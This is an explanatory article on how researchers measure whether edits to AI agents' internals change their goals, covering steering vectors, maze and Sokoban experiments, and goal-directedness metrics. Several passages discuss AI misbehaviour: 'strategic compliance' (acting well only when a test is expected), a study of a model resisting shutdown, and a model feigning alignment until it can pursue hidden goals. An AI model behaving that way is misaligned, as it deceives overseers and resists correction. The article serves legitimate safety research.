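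The **α-controllable set** contains the outcomes that are reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting states. For example, a conversation can open in four ways, and the user asks for a sentence with a length from 1 to 10. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings. With α = 0.25, an outcome must be reachable from at least three openings, so those four lengths make up the controllable set.

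**Calibration** is whether the outcome matches the request. A model may be able to write sentences of any length and still give eight words to someone who asked for three.

Measures of control also depend on the type of input. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering almost always puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. So a reachable set worked out for prompts may not apply to steering, and success with steering doesn't show that a prompt could do the same.

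### How many tests does it take?

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate these sets by sampling. They sort outcomes into *N* bins and ignore any bin that comes up with probability less than *p*. A bin with probability *p* escapes *m* independent samples with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of missing at least one of *N* such bins is then at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*m*. Keeping this below δ gives their first theorem:

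*m* ≥ log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*), with *m* also at least *N*

For ten bins, with *p* and δ both 0.05, the theorem requires 104 samples from one starting state. In a test on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, about 40 samples were enough, so the theorem's requirement was somewhat higher than necessary in that case.

The second theorem gives the number of starting states, *k*. The procedure keeps only the outcomes that it reached from every starting state it sampled. An outcome that is reachable from fewer than 1 − α of all starting states survives *k* of these checks with probability below (1 − α)^*k*. If ε is the amount of error allowed in the estimated set and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it, then

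*k* ≥ log(εδ) / log(1 − α)

With ε = δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Share of starting states that may be exceptions (α) | Starting states needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57 |
| 0.01 | 597 |
| 0.001 | 5,989 |

The experiments in *GenCtrl* used α = 0.1, so an outcome can count as controllable even if it is unreachable from one in ten openings.

The full estimate takes more samples, because all the reachable sets must be right at once. If each of 57 sets has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 5%. Raising each set's chance to 99.99% takes 225 samples per starting state, or about 13,000 conversations in total. With α = 0.001, a similar overall confidence of about 94% takes around 1.9 million conversations.

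The threshold *p* matters just as much for safety. At *p* = 0.05, the method isn't guaranteed to find a harmful reply that appears in 1% of sampled conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping the number of bins small, for instance by sorting replies only into safe and unsafe. Even then, lowering *p* to 0.001 requires about 3,700 samples from each starting state.

These guarantees require no knowledge of how the model works, so they are unusually general. But Cheng and colleagues stress that each guarantee holds only for the distributions of inputs and starting states, and the method of scoring outcomes, that the tester chose.

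### Reaching an outcome is not the same as getting it on request

In the main language task, a model had to write a very short story with a requested formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the story's formality. Users had up to five turns and told the model its score after each miss. Without examples in the prompt, none of the three small models could reach the whole range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

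Full coverage did not mean that the models matched the requested scores precisely. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate of the three, typically missed by about 0.09 when it had examples. In one conversation, it was asked for text with 25.65% formality, scored 12.27%, and reached 25.24% on the second try. In another, it was asked for 96.31% and scored 99.72%, and its later attempts stayed above 99.6% even though the user kept replying that the text was too formal. All the replies in this second conversation fell within the study's tolerance of 0.1, but the feedback was clearly not moving the model towards the requested score.

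Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage without examples rose with size. Accuracy also improved but levelled off sooner, and the 14-billion-parameter model still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a score at random.

An image generator can produce a full range of outputs without reliably producing the one requested. Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation. Two of the generators produced the whole range of saturations, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

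Reachability shows only that an outcome can follow a sampled input. It doesn't show that the outcome will follow a particular input or, when the model is random, that the input affected it at all. Suppose someone asks for a number and then rolls a die. Every face comes up eventually, so every number is reachable, but the request has no effect on the roll. Mutual information between request and outcome is zero for the die, so it detects the lack of control that coverage misses.

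Coverage can catch failures that an average misses. When asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B was right nearly all the time on average, yet the test did not classify it as controllable. The procedure keeps only outcomes reached from every sampled opening, so a single opening from which the model never gave an even number removes "even" from the set.

### Two edits with the same average

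Random failures and failures tied to particular inputs can produce the same average success rate. For example, an edit with a 0.9 chance of success on every input has the same expected average as an edit that always succeeds on 90% of inputs and always fails on the rest.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a consistency score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If *p* is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

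| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Inputs on which ten runs all succeed | 35% | 90% |
| Inputs on which at least one of ten runs succeeds | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Chance that two runs on one input disagree | 18% | 0% |
| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1 |

Edit B's perfect score does not make it safer, because an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1. The score means little without the success rate. A test based on the fourth row needs only two runs of each input to tell these edits apart, provided it uses the same temperature as the real system.

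The difference also determines how much a researcher gains by studying the inputs. Suppose each edit has a "left" and a "right" setting, and failure means going the other way. Without knowing the input, a researcher has 0.53 bits of control with either edit. If they learn which inputs reverse edit B, they can switch the setting on those inputs and gain the remaining 0.47 bits. Studying inputs doesn't help with edit A, because its failures come from noise. If edit B's failing inputs instead produced the same move under both settings, identifying them would only tell the researcher when not to rely on the edit.

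Real agents show both kinds of failure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating ordinary software, given ten runs per task, succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on only about 36%. So they never succeeded on roughly 22% of tasks and succeeded only some of the time on about 42%. If failure had depended on the task alone, the 78% and 36% figures would have been equal. If every task had had the same chance of success, almost none would have succeeded in all ten runs.

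*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that an agent's scores depended more on the task than on chance. The agent ran Anthropic's Sonnet model on 87 tasks, five times each. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance in its scores, and differences between runs of the same task accounted for the other 22%. The agent passed 19.3% of all runs, and it passed 12 tasks (13.8%) on all five runs. If its chance of passing had been 19.3% on every task, it would have passed all five runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. Another 12 tasks had mixed results, with the agent passing some runs and failing others.

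Both studies measured whether agents completed tasks, so their proportions may not hold for edits to a goal. The proportions can also shift from one round of testing to the next. The Sonnet agent's results varied between runs on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. In a separate round with the same configuration on 50 of those tasks, they varied on 46%.

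## How can one tell whether the goal changed or only the behaviour?

Suppose an agent has to choose between two outcomes, A and B. A simple model of noisy choice gives the probability that it chooses A as

P(A) = σ(β × (*U*ₐ − *U*ᵦ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

*U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are how much the agent values each outcome, and β is how consistently it acts on its preferences. β works like the inverse of temperature.

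Let β be 2, and let the agent value B one unit more than A. It then chooses A 12% of the time. If an edit makes the agent value A one unit more than B instead, it chooses A 88% of the time. Its goal has reversed, though it still acts against that goal in about one choice out of eight. A different edit sets β to 0 and leaves the values unchanged. The agent now chooses A 50% of the time, because its preferences no longer affect what it does. Dahl's *M* is 0.76 for the first edit and 0.38 for the second, so an edit can have half the effect of a full reversal without changing the goal.

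A researcher who sees only that choices of A rose from 12% to 50% can't tell whether the agent stopped acting on its preferences or became indifferent between A and B. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that choices reveal only the product of β (how strongly the values affect choices) and the values, so analysts usually set β to 1 by convention.

Other choices can help. Add an outcome C, which the agent values one unit more than B:

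| Choice | Before the edit | β falls to 0 | A gains one unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| A over C | 2% | 50% | 12% |
| B over C | 12% | 50% | 12% |

The last row is the most useful, because a change in how much the agent values A shouldn't affect a choice between B and C.

Hess and Rose's *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* discusses a limit of this method for data on people's choices. If the weights people give to different considerations change in different proportions, their preferences have changed. But if all the weights shrink by the same factor, people may be choosing less consistently or may care less about everything, and you can't tell which from their choices alone. For an AI, a researcher could also test tasks unrelated to the edit. If the agent has become erratic at those too, the weights probably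 shrank because it is choosing less consistently.

### Rival explanations of a shift

An AI's behaviour can change for reasons other than a changed goal or lower consistency. Suppose a purchasing agent used to pick the cheapest supplier but, after an edit meant to make it care about pollution, usually picks the cleanest one.

| Explanation | What may have happened | Observation that would support it |
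|---|---|---|
| Altered goal | It now values low pollution | It also picks cleaner couriers and packaging, and looks up emissions figures without being told to |
| Altered belief | It thinks the cleanest supplier is the cheapest | It goes back to the old supplier once it has the correct prices |
| Lost competence | It can no longer compare prices | It fails when someone asks only which price is lowest |
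| Different response style | It favours the first supplier on the list, or just talks more about the environment | Its choice changes when the list is in a new order, or its purchases don't match its words |
| Strategic compliance | It picks the cleanest supplier because it expects a test | It goes back to the old supplier when it has reason to think nobody is checking |

Misreading the task counts as a case of altered belief. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test environment in which models had resisted being shut down, which looked like a drive to survive. The paper studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning suggested a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. This is good evidence against a survival drive strong enough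 to override clear instructions in that environment. The result is also consistent with a weaker drive that affects behaviour only when instructions leave room for it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to separate lost competence from lack of pursuit. In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only job. They then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that well, and calculate

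goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

For example, if random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and full use of its ability would give 17 cm, the score is 0.5. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

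The same comparison can be made before and after an edit. If the agent does worse on the whole task and on each part alone, it has lost competence, which can happen because steering sometimes damages abilities it was not meant to affect. If it does worse on the whole task but still does each part well, it has stopped applying its abilities to the old goal. If a new goal has replaced the old one, the score for the new goal should also have risen.

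Response style is the easiest explanation to test, and Gao and colleagues tested it by reassigning the answer letters. Strategic compliance is the hardest to test, because an agent that can recognise tests may behave well in all of them.

### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function, a set of numbers for how much it values each state or action, from what it does. The answer is not unique. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons:

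- An agent that values everything equally might do anything, so that explanation fits any behaviour.
- Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes nothing about the best action.
- One environment may not separate two goals. A mouse that runs to a corner with cheese and a lamp in it may want either.

The first two reasons are mostly harmless. New environments can remove the third, for example by putting the cheese and the lamp in different corners. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign how actions lead from one state to another needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward function as fully as possible. But their proof assumes the agent always acts optimally.

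In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study noisy agents instead. An agent may take an action because it likes the immediate result or because it likes where the action leads, and its policy in a single environment doesn't show which. In a maze with 25 squares and four possible moves on each, the reward function has 100 numbers. The probabilities of the four moves on a square must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 75 independent numbers, 25 too few to determine the reward function.

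Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can remove this freedom, except for a constant added to every reward. Observing it under two different rates of discounting future rewards also works. But they assume that the observer already knows how noisy the agent is, which amounts to knowing β. If an edit made the agent noisier and the observer didn't realise, the observer would wrongly conclude that its rewards had changed.

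The ambiguity is even more basic when nobody knows how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns rewards into actions. Any behaviour that fits one pair also fits a pair with the opposite rewards and an opposite planner. In the two-outcome example, an agent with β = −2 that values B more than A chooses A 88% of the time. An agent with β = 2 that values A more does the same, so observing more choices cannot separate them.

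Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the agent's preferences and its planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original, and that some absurd explanations are simpler than any sensible one. In one of these, the agent has no preferences and its planner just produces the observed actions. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour.

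If an agent still competently pursues other goals that people assign to it after a goal edit, it seems reasonable to assume that its planner has not started choosing actions that work against its goals. A planner that works against only the edited goal would fit the same evidence, but nothing about a typical edit gives a reason to expect one.

Even if an AI's goal is known, differences in belief make its behaviour hard to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned their exact success rates for its usual patients, which are 60% for the first and 40% for the second. The AI must then treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the earlier data equally well, but one implies that the first treatment will succeed for 80% of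 the new patients and the second for 20%, while the other implies 40% for the first and 80% for the second. Two AIs with the same goal and identical records could therefore choose differently. If an edited agent behaves unexpectedly in a new setting, the edit may have changed its model of the world, or the setting may have revealed a belief it already had.

It can also be unclear which goal to test for. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether a mouse that runs to cheese wants that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for the question here, because an observer may be able to show that no plausible description of an agent's old goal fits its behaviour after an edit, even without knowing exactly what the old goal was.

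### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Another approach is to measure how well a proposed goal predicts what the agent does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call their version maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that achieves that level. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actions, and measure how much better it predicts them than random guessing does.

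In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy gives the mouse's actual moves an average log probability of −0.50 (using natural logarithms), compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because reliably avoiding cheese differs from chance too. So the score can stay the same when the goal reverses, which is the change that matters most. The agent that chose A 12% of the time and then 88% of the time scores 0.33 for A in both cases, while the agent whose β fell to 0 drops from 0.33 to 0. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance would fix this.

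The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. An agent pursuing something that nobody measured may appear to have no goal.

### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

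Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes where it had to reach a marked square. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floor to dense walls, with ten mazes for each combination of size and wall density.

The behavioural tests mostly support the claim that the model was pursuing the marked square. It made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes, but rotating, reflecting or transposing a maze, or swapping its start and destination, made no statistically significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the destination in every run.

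When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. These detours alone can't show whether the model had a second goal of collecting keys or only a learned habit, because either would explain them equally well.

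The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the destination within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, including 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze. Many moves that looked like failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were.

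That figure needs some caution. The model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%), so the reconstruction is an imperfect guide to what the model "believed". Some moves that were wrong in the real maze would also look right by chance on a slightly inaccurate map. Activations can also contain information that a model doesn't act on, as Luo and colleagues found, and the failed single-layer edits don't rule that out here.

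### Would steering reach a pretender's goal?

Panickssery and colleagues hoped that their steering method, contrastive activation addition, might change something deeper than a model's answers. One of them, Alex Turner, argued for this in a forum post, using a question that asks a model whether it will accept a new core goal. Answer A accepts and answer B objects. Once training has made the model choose A almost every time, further training on this question has almost no effect. Steering instead compares the model's activations after each answer. If they still differ, for example in something like the model's intentions, the steering vector can use a difference that training on the answer did not remove.

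A reader replied with a harder case, in which the model has ambitious goals of its own and pretends to be aligned until it can act on them. It already answers A, and more training on A would mostly reinforce the pretence. After answer B, its activations might reflect a decision that it is time to rebel, to confess and cooperate, or to act stupid. The reader wondered whether steering might then make the model reveal what it was thinking, and whether writing answer B into the prompt would do the same.

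The reply in the discussion compared the model to a hungry person who has learned always to turn towards the doughnut shop at a junction, so rewarding that turn can't teach them anything more. But the person wants doughnuts more when near the shop than when walking away from it, and adding that difference in mood would make them want doughnuts wherever they were. Steering might likewise change a model's "mood" without rewiring it. The reply acknowledged that this analogy might be wrong.

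The researchers make the steering vector by subtracting the activations after the objecting answer from those after the accepting one, so anything equally active after both cancels out. Suppose one activation tracks the hidden goal and another tracks keeping up the pretence. If they are (3, 2) after the accepting answer and (3, −1) after the objecting one, the steering vector is (0, 3), and adding it strengthens the pretence but leaves the hidden goal at 3. If the hidden goal is less active after the accepting answer, so that the first pair is (1, 2), the vector is (−2, 3), and adding it weakens the goal and strengthens the pretence.

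The doughnut analogy assumes that the wanted motive varies between the two contexts. A committed pretender's goal might stay the same in both, since it would be the reason for either answer. The researchers also put each answer into the text themselves, and Turner notes that the model they used was good at rationalising whichever answer it had apparently given. Its activations may therefore reflect the excuse it is about to make more than any motive for choosing. Turner also warns that a vector named "corrigibility" (willingness to accept correction) may not produce the kind of corrigibility that researchers have in mind.

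Another forum post, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, describes a more modest hope. A deceptive model might ignore a prompt telling it to be honest, but steering could force it to behave well by controlling its activations directly. Both sides could accept this, because forcing good behaviour doesn't require changing the goal. But the old goal might return wherever the vector failed. To test this, researchers could train a model to have a known goal and conceal it, steer the model with a vector made without knowledge of that goal, and then give it chances to pursue the goal when it seems to be unobserved.

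### What would count as a changed goal?

The best evidence would be a coherent change across tasks that were not used to make the edit. Suppose an edit is meant to reverse a preference, and researchers test it on ten new tasks that each offer a choice between the old goal and the new one. An agent whose goal had reversed, with β = 2 and a difference of one unit, would choose the new goal at least eight times with probability 89%, compared with 5% for an agent choosing at random. So a goal change can be clear from the overall pattern even when no single action is certain.

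The tasks have to differ in ways that separate the rival explanations. The labels and the order of the options should vary, and the agent should have accurate information about which action leads to which outcome. Otherwise a preference for the letter A, or a false belief, could also produce a result of eight out of ten.

If the goal has changed, the means the agent uses should change too. If an edit gives a maze agent a new destination behind a locked door, the agent should fetch the key, but ignore it once the door is open. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result. When an agent's decisions can affect a final outcome only through certain intermediate steps, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards those steps as towards the outcome. In a long task, a real change of goal should therefore show well before the end. An edit would fail this test if it only made the agent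 talk about the new destination, or step towards it from an adjacent square.

The agent should also remain as competent at each part of the task as before, and should still be able to pursue the old goal when someone explicitly assigns it. An agent that no longer reaches the cheese because it can't find its way still has the cheese as its goal.

An agent that was only pretending to have the new goal could pass all of these tests. To get evidence against pretence, researchers need situations in which the agent would gain by returning to its old goal and sees no sign of a test. A capable agent may still recognise these situations as tests. Internal evidence would help most, especially if researchers could find activations that track the old goal and show that changing them redirected the agent before the edit but no longer affects its choices.

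## How far have edits to internal goals redirected AI agents?

The most ambitious kind of goal edit would replace an AI's goal outright. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and giving it a different goal. The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept that matches what people want it to aim for, such as doing what the user intends. It also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process that can work out how to reach whatever target it receives. Researchers would locate the concept and the search process, then connect them.

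If this worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers chose. The designers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth also doubted that the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

Commenters under the post questioned whether trained networks contain such a search process. Searching takes a lot of computation, so a network that can compare only ten plans, or even a million, needs rules of thumb to come up with good ones, and those rules may suit only the old goal. One commenter cited the chess program Stockfish, which speeds up its search with rules about which moves tend to win. Those rules would be little help if the goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, and its table of solved endgames would be useless.

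Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, you can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. People also often take on unfamiliar tasks, so something in them seems to accept new goals. The main critic came to accept that a network could work this way, but still expected real networks to be more specialised. The critic also preferred methods that remain useful when researchers only partly understand a network, as in every experiment so far.

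### Changing where the goal appears to be

Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network in an early test of whether anyone could redirect an agent by changing its internals. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers looked at about 5,000 forks where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, they correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. So the network had at least two goals in the behavioural sense, and the layout of the maze partly determined which one it pursued.

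About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a coarse map of the maze. The researchers picked out 11 channels with high values where the cheese was and replaced their values with those from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure would be close to zero. The 60% of cases where the cheese was somewhere else but the move stayed the same are not all failures, since the new location may be in the same direction from the fork as the old one.

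To send the network to a chosen square, they raised the activation at the matching point of one channel, or of all eleven. They scored the result by the probability of each correct move on the direct route, using the geometric mean over the route's *n* steps:

score = (π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) × … × π(*aₙ* | *sₙ*))^(1/*n*)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all reachable squares was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. Putting real cheese on the target square produced a higher score than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

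A score of 0.695 doesn't mean that the edit works 70% of the time. If every correct move has probability 0.695, the agent follows a 20-step route without a wrong move in only 0.695²⁰, or about 0.07%, of runs. It may reach the target much more often than that, because it can turn back after a mistake. The score doesn't determine how often, since very different agents can get the same one. An agent that makes the right move with probability 0.99 at 19 steps, but with probability 0.001 at one crucial fork, also scores about 0.70. It will almost always go somewhere else, whereas an agent that makes the right move with probability 0.695 at every step may well reach the target.

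The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes for these tests, so no visible reward competed with the edit. Even so, the scores fell as the target got further from the route to the top-right corner. The edit still raised the score at every distance, but it gave much more control near that route than far from it.

The researchers also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. An edit that works in one direction therefore may not work in reverse. Adding the cheese vector may have had no effect because the network already detected the cheese, so a second copy of the signal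 made no difference.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. A vector from one maze also seemed to work in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results look more like a changed belief than a changed goal, because the network behaves as though the cheese were absent. Similarly, moving the cheese signal to another square can send the agent to a new place without giving it a new kind of goal.

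### Changing the plan

Other researchers have edited an agent's internal representation of what it is about to do, instead of where its goal appears to be. Several used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), researchers trained probes, simple readouts of a network's activations, to predict which way the network would later push each box. When they edited the activations to change a probe's prediction, the later pushes changed too. They considered this strong evidence that the network uses a plan, but found very little evidence that it searches among alternatives.

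Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found more signs of search in a similar network. The network appeared to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and to revise routes that didn't work. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. At every step, they added a vector meaning "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the direction of the long route to the square where it began, until the agent had set off along it.

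In one set of 200 levels, the edit made the agent take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, it made the agent push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of similar size worked in about 30% of the first set and 4% to 32% of the second, so some of the success may come from simply disrupting the original plan, though the chosen vectors did far better.

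Both routes in these levels solve the puzzle. The edits changed how the agent reached its goal, and left the goal itself alone.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels of a Sokoban network store its planned moves, so that researchers can read much of the plan without a probe. They measured how often editing different parts of the network could switch it to another move, using 10,000 moves:

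| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, in the channels that feed the output | 99.7% |
| Next move, in the channels at the agent's own square | 98.9% |
| Planned box moves, in their channels | 86.3% |
| Planned box moves, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Planned agent moves, in their channels | 53.2% |
| Planned agent moves, using a probe | 20.7% |

Edits closest to the output are the most reliable, but they control only the next move. Anyone relying on them would have to know the right move at every step and would in effect be playing the game for the agent. Editing the plan requires less knowledge, because the network fills in the details, but it works less often.

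The scores for planned agent moves are low partly because the researchers included moves on which the agent was pushing a box, when those plans don't matter. That doesn't explain why editing the channels worked more than twice as often as using a probe. The probe could predict the agent's movements, but the direction it had learned was poor for steering them.

### Readable information that doesn't drive the choice

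A probe can even be accurate without detecting a goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* (2025) tested Wentworth's idea on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Probes on the agent's activations predicted well what it would gather, make or achieve next. But probes given only the game's description of the scene did just as well, because the scene and the agent's inventory usually make the sensible next step obvious. Steering along the directions from the activation probes did not make the agent pursue other goals.

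Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows or one only for making torches. For each reward, the researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for it to do as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

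This is a large and fairly compact change in what the agent pursues, but it isn't retargeting in Wentworth's sense. Each set of weights came from training on one particular reward, and the researcher found no common slot that would accept any goal. The researcher thought it more likely that the weights only strengthen a reflex, such as attacking any cow that comes into view, but the results don't settle this.

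Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, give a precise example of how steering can pick up the wrong information. Their agent can reach its destination by an upper or a lower route. They collected runs along both routes and tried to make the agent prefer one of them. The table gives the probability of the requested route:

| Method | Upper route requested | Lower route requested |
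|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Further training of the weights | 86% | 92% |

Contrastive activation addition is the averaging method that Panickssery and colleagues used on a chat model. COAST and K-Steer are more elaborate but also learn from the difference between activations on wanted and unwanted runs. None of the three did much better than a random vector.

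The agent's network has no memory, so its activations depend only on where the agent is. At the fork, they are the same whether it is about to go up or down, so subtracting one set from the other gives zero. They differ only after the agent has chosen a route. A vector averaged over whole runs therefore represents the agent's position on the upper route, which is little use for making the agent take that route.

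Policy gradient steering asks instead which change in the activations would have made each chosen action more likely:

*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) × ∇*ₕ* log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *G* is the reward that followed the action and *b* is a baseline, such as the usual reward. The last term is the direction in which a small change to the activations *h* most increases the log probability of the action.

Suppose the score for "up" is the first of two activations, the score for "down" is zero, and "up" has probability 0.43. The last term is then (0.57, 0) for going up and (−0.43, 0) for going down. With a reward of 1 for up, −1 for down and a baseline of zero, the run that goes up contributes (0.57, 0) and the run that goes down contributes (0.43, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0), raises the score for "up", even though the activations at the fork were the same in both runs.

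The contrastive methods failed here, but they don't fail on every network. Panickssery and colleagues also compared activations recorded after an answer had appeared, and their vectors shifted a chat model's answers. Still, the failure here shows that researchers can sometimes read an agent's choice from its activations without being able to use them to change that choice.

Policy gradient steering was less reliable in a more complex environment. Poupart and colleagues applied it to AI football teams to increase passing. One team went from an average of 6 completed passes per match to 30. In a separate experiment, with vectors fitted to each team's own play, a team that normally completed 70 passes per match dropped to 28. Each average comes from only five matches, but a drop that large is hard to explain by chance.

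### Editing activations or adding a sentence

Language model agents add another difficulty because they write out their reasoning before they act. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, the model Arghal and colleagues had tested, in a small grid with a key and a locked door.

The researchers used the model's activations to estimate what it "believed" about its position, the key and the door, and used its choices to infer how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by not taking the best move according to those beliefs. The average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.27 after it had reasoned, so its moves seemed to fit its beliefs better after reasoning, even though its position became harder to decode. These figures are rough because the inferred values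 predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The interventions give clearer evidence. At various points in the model's reasoning, the researchers made it answer at once and recorded which of the four moves it favoured. They edited its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, from which they could predict fairly well how decided it was. The results were poor:

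- Adding a steering vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size.
- Replacing a few dimensions of the activations with values from a run that favoured another move never produced that move.
- Replacing the whole 12-token state at one layer produced the other run's move in 20.8% of cases.

Adding one sentence to the reasoning was far more effective. The sentence stated that the model's second choice was the correct move. It always changed the model's answer when the model had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would otherwise have made. When that probability was 0.95 or more, the sentence changed the answer in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the answer only 9.6% of the time.

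Editing 12 tokens may have had much less effect than adding one sentence because the model's reasoning was typically about 1,500 tokens long, and an edit at one layer leaves the earlier text intact for later layers to draw on. A new sentence passes through every layer. This explanation would fit Arghal and colleagues' finding that replacing activations changed the model's moves only when they did it at all layers together. The probe's target may also have mattered, since the probe predicted how decided the model was, not which move it had decided on. Okcu and colleagues stress that they tested only certain layers and directions, so a better activation edit may exist.

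The sentence didn't edit the model's goal either. It stated which move was correct, and the model could accept that while still trying to reach the same destination. The researchers also measured the answer immediately afterwards. If the model had kept reasoning, it might have checked the grid and changed its answer.

Text in a model's context can be hard to override by adding more text. In another test, the researchers gave the model reasoning that it had written for a different decision. The model then assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move this reasoning favoured, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Telling it to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its answer in only 5.8% of cases.

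### What redundancy implies

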